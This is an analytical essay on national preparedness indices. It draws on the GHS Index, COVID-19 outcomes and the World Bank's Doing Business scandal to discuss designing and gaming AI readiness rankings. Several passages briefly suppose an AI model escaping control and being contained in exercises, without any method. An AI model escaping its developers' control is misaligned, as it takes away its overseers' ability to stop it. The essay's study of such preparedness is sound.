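NTI answered the criticism early in the pandemic with a piece in *Risky Business* subtitled "Leading the World by GHS Index Score, not by Response". It argued that people had misunderstood the American score of 83.5, because the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared and every country had important gaps. Ledesma and colleagues add that the measures were "an inventory of the resources and plans available within each nation", never a predictive model. Bollyky and colleagues, whose results were much less favorable to the index, agree that its makers did not design it to predict outcomes. They think capabilities such as laboratory capacity may still prove important against a different disease.

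An index can accurately record a country's capacity even if the government uses that capacity badly. Conflicting messages from politicians and health officials, for example, did not reduce the number of American laboratories. But a label such as "most prepared" encourages people to expect better results. This defence is also hard to reconcile with the makers' use of favourable findings, because anyone who cites good outcomes as evidence for an index should accept bad outcomes as evidence against it. In GHS Index's account of the 2023 study, the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had lower mortality than less prepared ones. With a correlation of −0.39, and assuming that both measures followed a bell curve, only about 63 per cent of countries in the top half of the index would be in the better half on deaths.

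### Which lessons carry over to AI

The evidence applies most directly to a pandemic that someone started with help from AI, because the population's age, public trust, hospitals and death records would matter as they did in 2020.

The clearest lesson for other AI emergencies is to measure exposure separately from readiness. Travel from China predicted when a country would find its first COVID-19 case far better than the country's detection score did, and the age of the population predicted deaths. The AI equivalents might be the share of banks that rely on one model, or the amount of rented computing power on which an escaped model could run.

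The reporting problem also applies to AI, and may be worse there. Deaths usually leave some record, but a company can fix a near miss without telling anyone. As reporting laws take effect, the places with the best rules will probably show the sharpest rise in recorded incidents.

The finding on trust is harder to apply to AI. Containing COVID-19 required billions of people to change their behaviour, so it mattered whether they trusted officials and one another. Stopping an escaped model might require a few hundred people at a developer, cloud companies and government agencies to act within hours. Trust between those organisations could be important, but surveys that ask whether most people can be trusted don't measure it. Public trust would matter more if a government had to persuade people to stop using a compromised AI service.

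Another difference is that the pandemic lasted years, so a country that started badly had time to build test centres or buy vaccines. Goldschmidt's reversal between 2020 and 2021 may partly reflect richer countries doing this. An AI incident that is over in two days would leave no time for it, so existing capacity could matter more than it did against COVID-19. Attackers, unlike a virus, can also choose their targets. A criminal with an AI tool may look for the country with the weakest defences, which would make good preparation look more effective than it did in the pandemic.

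### What a test for AI would need

A useful test would start with a common record of incidents, including who was affected and how severely. Some of this material already exists, such as METR's independent investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To compare governments, investigators would also have to record when each national agency learned of an incident and what it did next.

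A fair comparison of response times depends on when the clock starts. Suppose country F notices an intrusion 10 hours after it begins and contains it at hour 30, while country G notices one at hour 40 and contains it at hour 50. F took 20 hours from discovery to containment and G took only 10, but measured from the start of the intrusion, F was 20 hours faster. Only measuring from the start accounts for F's better monitoring, and this usually requires logs from the developer or cloud company.

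Real incidents will be too few and too different for some time to test whether readiness scores predict performance, so exercises would have to supply most of the data. An organiser could give every country the same simulated escape of an AI system, with the same clues at the same times, and score what officials did. This would remove differences in exposure and reporting, but also panic, real political pressure and the chance that a company refuses to cooperate. A good result in an exercise is therefore weaker evidence than one in an emergency.

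If the true correlation between readiness scores and exercise results were 0.39, a study of 24 countries would fail to detect it about half the time. A study would need around 50 countries to detect it four times out of five.

Finally, researchers should register their forecasts before a crisis begins. In the COVID-19 studies, researchers chose the outcomes, dates and adjustments after the pandemic had started. Five outcomes, three dates and a choice about whether to adjust for age allow 30 possible tests. If the index had no predictive value and the tests were independent, there would still be a 79 per cent chance that at least one was significant at the 5 per cent level. In practice the tests would overlap, which lowers that chance, but researchers could still be tempted to report only the significant results.

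A registered forecast could give each country a probability of containing the simulated model within 24 hours. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. For a country that succeeds, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Researchers would then compare the scores of forecasts based on the index with those based on income alone. If the index did no better, it would add no predictive value beyond income. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a pilot forecasting study on the effects of faster AI research, and a similar study could cover governments.

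### Scores that go out of date

Even a score that passed such a test might not stay valid for long. In November 2026 METR reported that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. At that rate of doubling, horizons grow about tenfold between two annual editions of an index. If the data are already six months old on publication, they are 18 months old when the next edition replaces them, and horizons have grown about 32-fold since the data were collected.

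Epidemic preparedness changes far more slowly. The GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021) profile shows the same health system score, 75.2, for 2019 and 2021. Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical results from the two editions, so a two-year-old score was good enough for their purpose.

An AI index can mislead because a country's capacity can stay the same while the job grows. Suppose a public testing body times three skilled people on each of 20 tasks, as a baseline for a model. If each task takes 27 hours, the work takes 1,620 hours, or about one person's working year. If the tasks grew to 270 hours each, the work would take about ten working years. A body that hired nobody in that time would keep its score for staff, although it could do only a tenth of the work.

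If AI advances faster, countries' readiness rankings may remain more reliable than their scores. Faster progress makes managing its risks harder for every country, so the best prepared could still outperform the others even if all of them fell short. A minister who read only the ranking would miss that shortfall.

The tenfold figure describes benchmark tasks, and its use as a guide to real work is disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can handle in practice are shorter and that their length has grown much more slowly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. These are good reasons to doubt the exact number. But *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year.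 Even that rate would make a two-year-old score for testing capacity misleading.

An index team can't correct old scores by a fixed amount each year, because the pace also changes. The post expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure is still about tenfold a year. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

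The team can update some indicators more often than others. Every quarter, it could check the number of testers, their access to unreleased models and the date of the last exercise, and publish each figure with the date it was checked. It could also replace the number of testers with the share of major new models they examined before release. That share would fall without any change of method if the testers stopped keeping up.

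## How governments respond to being ranked

Even an up-to-date score can mislead, because governments react to their rank. A low rank may lead a government to fix a real weakness, or it may lead officials to look for the easiest way to raise the score, which can leave the country no better prepared. Most of the evidence on both reactions comes from the World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there. The World Bank ended the report in 2021, after an investigation into changes its staff had made to the data.

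### How rankings put pressure on governments

*The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (Kelley and Simmons, 2019) argues that public ratings work mainly through reputation. Annual ratings invite comparison with other countries, and ministers care how voters and foreign officials see the result. Kelley and Simmons's earlier paper, *Politics by Number*, found that countries were more likely to criminalize human trafficking once the United States began rating them in its annual report on the subject, and that countries on the report's watch list were also more likely to do so. The ratings affected legislation, but a new criminal offence may lead to no prosecutions.

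The World Bank designed its Doing Business ranking to put pressure on governments. Staff counted the procedures, days and costs that a standard small or medium-sized company would face in tasks such as registering, paying taxes and getting credit. Ten indicators fed the overall ranking of 190 countries, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. A country generally rose by making its rules fewer, faster or cheaper, regardless of what the rules protected. World Bank staff said in 2005 that they wanted a single rank because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

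*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) tested whether governments respond to being ranked. The World Bank had published several years of data before it ranked every country in 2006, so the study compared four measures of starting a business in 134 countries before and after that year. All four improved faster afterwards, but only the cost and the number of procedures still did once the model allowed for a steady trend over time. The cost fell immediately by about 5 per cent and the number of procedures by about 2 per cent, and the model implies eventual falls of about 15 and 9 per cent. Both results were significant only at the 10 per cent level. The test may understate the effect, because the World Bank had already printed lists of the best and worst countries in 2005.

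By 2015, more than 50 countries had set up committees to use the Doing Business data. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while countries without a committee made 1.2 and fell 13. Each reform also moved countries with a committee up about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for the rest, which suggests that the committees picked reforms for their effect on the rank. But nobody recorded when the committees began, so some governments may have set one up after they had already started to climb.

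To test whether investors respond to the rank itself, one experiment presented 150 American investment professionals with an unnamed country that had India's growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some were told that it ranked 30th on Doing Business, some that it ranked 130th, and some were given no rank. On a seven-point scale of willingness to recommend investing, the group told 30th scored 1.1 points higher than the group told 130th, but only 0.15 points higher than the group given no rank, and that smaller difference could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, a bad rank deterred investors more than a good rank attracted them, so governments near the bottom may have the strongest reason to manage their score.

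None of this shows that the reforms helped anyone. Doshi and colleagues did not judge the reforms' quality, and they liken the problem to teaching to the test. They also cite a study that found the Doing Business rankings, which were based on formal rules, were largely unrelated to what companies reported in the World Bank's own surveys. In some countries with poor marks for construction permits, firms got permits faster than in countries with better marks.

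### How the World Bank's data came to change

Many governments have set a target rank. Doshi and colleagues found 51 news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials in 26 countries on the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, and in half of those countries officials had committed to a target. Russia aimed to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. A government with such a target can change its rules or press the publisher to change the score.

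*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers the World Bank hired, gives the fullest account of that pressure. In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China was important to the talks. Chinese officials had complained for months that their country's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The draft of *Doing Business 2018* then ranked China 85th because, although its score had risen, similar countries had improved more.

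Aides to the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which put it 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. Staff also considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, but that would have lifted other countries too. Finally, a few team leaders looked for data points they could defend interpreting differently and changed three, on starting a business, credit and taxes. China's score rose by almost one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th.

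In the 2020 edition of Doing Business, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that the country would pass Jordan on a list of those that had improved most. This also changed the data for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system, but its rank stayed the same. Although an internal check had confirmed most of Azerbaijan's data, staff left out three of its reforms, and its score fell by almost two points. Investigators traced these changes to Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who was by then a director at the World Bank. He maintained that leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms was correct.

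Responsibility for the changes to China's ranking is still disputed. The investigators concluded that Georgieva had applied pressure, but found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. They accused no government of misconduct. According to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, Georgieva, who headed the International Monetary Fund by 2021, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

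The World Bank had a conflict of interest over its Doing Business ranking because it also sold advice to governments, some of it on improving the conditions that the ranking measured. After the 2018 edition, it arranged advisory projects with China on China's results, and Saudi Arabia had several large contracts with the Bank. A better rank made the advice look effective, and staff on the report said that colleagues who advised governments lobbied them for higher scores.

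Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) made them public that August. The lawyers began work in January 2021 and reported on 15 September. The next day the World Bank (2021) announced that it was discontinuing Doing Business.

### What Business Ready changed

The replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 with 50 economies and covered 101 in its second edition. The World Bank's *More about us* page describes the new method, which has no total score. The World Bank scores each economy on three pillars (regulations, public services and efficiency in practice) and ten topics, then sorts economies into five equal groups on each. A country can earn points for rules that benefit society, such as environmental protection, as well as for rules that make it easier to do business.

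Much of the evidence on practice comes from interviews with 150 to more than 1,000 firms per economy. For legal questions, the World Bank usually takes the middle answer of three to five private experts. Governments may fill in the same questionnaires, but staff use their answers only as a check. Staff follow written procedures, the data system logs changes, and anyone can download the data and recalculate the results.

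The World Bank surveys firms in each economy only every three years, which is tolerable for business permits but would be far too slow for AI testing capacity. Some critics object more to Business Ready's purpose than to its method. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank embarks on pilot phase of Business Ready project* (2024) reports campaigners' view that the project keeps its predecessor's bias towards private companies.

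The World Bank's 2025 business readiness report left out an overall ranking, but governments and newspapers soon supplied one. The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026) quotes the head of the country's Anti-Red Tape Authority welcoming 53rd place out of 101. The New Times' *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings* also gives Rwanda an overall place. Someone presumably averaged the pillars to get these results. Leaving out a total therefore does not remove the pressure of being ranked, although it leaves finance ministers without a single published number to lobby over.

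### AI rankings as targets

Governments have begun to set the same kind of target for AI rankings. In October 2024 Uzbekistan's president approved an AI strategy with four headline goals for 2030, including a place in the top 50 of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. The resolution, President of Uzbekistan's *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), makes the minister of digital technologies personally accountable for carrying it out.

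By August 2026, Uzbekistan had risen 25 places to 62nd in the government AI readiness index, according to President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026). The OECD's policy database lists a rise of 17 places in 2024 as recognition of the country's efforts. The other eight places came in the 2025 edition, which used a new method that makes the comparison unreliable. Eurasia Magazine's *Uzbekistan improves its ranking in global government AI readiness index* (2026) reports that the country did best on policy and strategy. Uzbekistan's spending has included $24 million on computing infrastructure. The ranking target may have helped to justify that spending, but it encourages the government to use AI rather than control it.

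Malaysia's digital minister said in 2025 that the country's next action plan would set targets for its standing in global AI rankings, according to The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025). Other governments present a rise in rank as an achievement. AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) reports a ministry's claim of "remarkable progress" from 145th to 118th, and *+14 spots in a year*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, does the same for Ukraine's rise. Egypt also climbed 14 places, but Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* shows that its score rose only from 55.6 to 57.5.

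No published evidence shows that any of these governments gamed the index. The announcements do show that ministers will have to explain a fall in the ranking, which will lead officials to look closely at which indicators are easiest to move.

### What each indicator costs to satisfy

A designer can prepare for this by asking how a government that cared only about its score would earn each point. The table lists indicators roughly from the easiest to satisfy to the hardest.

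| Indicator | Cheapest way to earn the credit | Stricter evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining an international declaration | A signature | A rule or budget that carries out a promise in it |
| National AI strategy | Adapt another country's document | Share of dated commitments met on time |
| Coordinating body | Give existing officials a second title | Its own budget and the power to direct other agencies |
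| Incident reporting channel | A web form | Time taken to answer test reports that auditors send in |
| Evaluation staff | Retitle people who run government IT | Payroll records and published tests of named models |
| Enforcement decisions | Small fines on small firms | Decisions against major developers that survive appeal |
| Completed exercise | A scripted meeting that everybody passes | Outside observers, a list of failures, and a repeat |

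A government can satisfy the first four in weeks and may be no better able to deal with an escaped model. The last three are harder to fake because even a poor version requires staff, money or legal authority. They can still be gamed, and they can be unfair. For example, a regulator whose companies already obey earns no credit under a count of enforcement decisions. An index should therefore use enforcement to confirm that a power works, and not give a higher score for more decisions.

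The weights in an index influence which indicators governments pursue. Suppose an index has ten indicators worth 10 points each. Five cost $200,000 each to satisfy, and the other five cost $10 million each, about a year's funding for the American testing centre. A minister with a target of 50 points can reach it for $1 million without hiring any testers. If the cheap indicators were worth 4 points each and the expensive ones 16, reaching 50 would cost at least $21 million, for all five cheap indicators and two expensive ones. Heavier weights also raise the reward for faking an expensive indicator, so they only work if somebody checks the evidence.

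Indicators that governments can easily meet still have some use. The State Comptroller of Israel's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) found that strategies led to action more effectively where it was clear who was in charge and how ministries should work together. An index designer could require a strategy and a named coordinating body for entry but award no points for them, so that a government could not raise its score with such items instead of employing testers.

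Some indicators can reward the wrong behaviour. If an index deducts points for recorded AI incidents, the easiest way for a government to improve its score is to stop recording them. An index avoids this by giving credit for handling incidents or exercises well.

### Publishers and safeguards

AI indices also have conflicts of interest. Chinese public funds paid for the AGILE Index, which ranked China first, and Alibaba co-founded the conference that published the 2026 tiers. Oxford Insights is a consultancy, and if it advises a government that it also ranks, it has a small version of the World Bank's problem. Such ties do not prove that anyone changed a score, but publishers should list their funders and government clients beside the results.

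Some safeguards would have worked better than others against the 2017 changes. Open data would probably not have exposed them, because outsiders would have seen only the final figures. One change gave China more credit for a law whose effect experts disagreed about, so the new figure was plausible. A log of every edit after a fixed date, with the reason and the approver's name, would have revealed more. Machen and colleagues also suggested that nobody outside the team should see the rankings until the report was final. That would have helped most, since the pressure grew when senior aides learned that China was about to fall in the rankings.

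Open data are better at exposing honest mistakes and arbitrary choices. Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready rankings offer a more transparent version* reports that the World Bank releases about 1,200 indicators per economy and the means to reproduce its results. The 2026 tiers, by contrast, were released without each country's 130 answers. Publishing the scoring rules makes gaming easier, since a ministry can see exactly what counts, but secret rules would be worse because nobody could tell a fair score from a doctored one. A publisher can announce the rules and check a random sample of countries in much greater depth, without saying beforehand which ones.

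Outside audits of an index have to check its inputs as well as its formula. The auditors of the Global Index on Responsible AI recalculated its ranks in 47 ways, which tests the method well but would not catch an altered answer. Catching one requires checking the documents or contacting the officials a government claims to employ. National audit offices are well placed to do this in their own countries because they can usually demand internal papers. Israel's comptroller published an audit that used more than 92 common questions in countries including Lithuania, Poland and Switzerland, and distinguished adopted strategies from drafts. Index compilers could accept such findings as evidence, but should consider that auditors are part of the state they assess and are more independent in some countries than in others.

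A publisher that never issues corrections has probably not looked for errors. Oxford Insights replaced its flawed 2025 scores within weeks. A more useful correction would list every country's old and new score with the reason for any change, so that a minister who had already announced the old rank could explain the new one.
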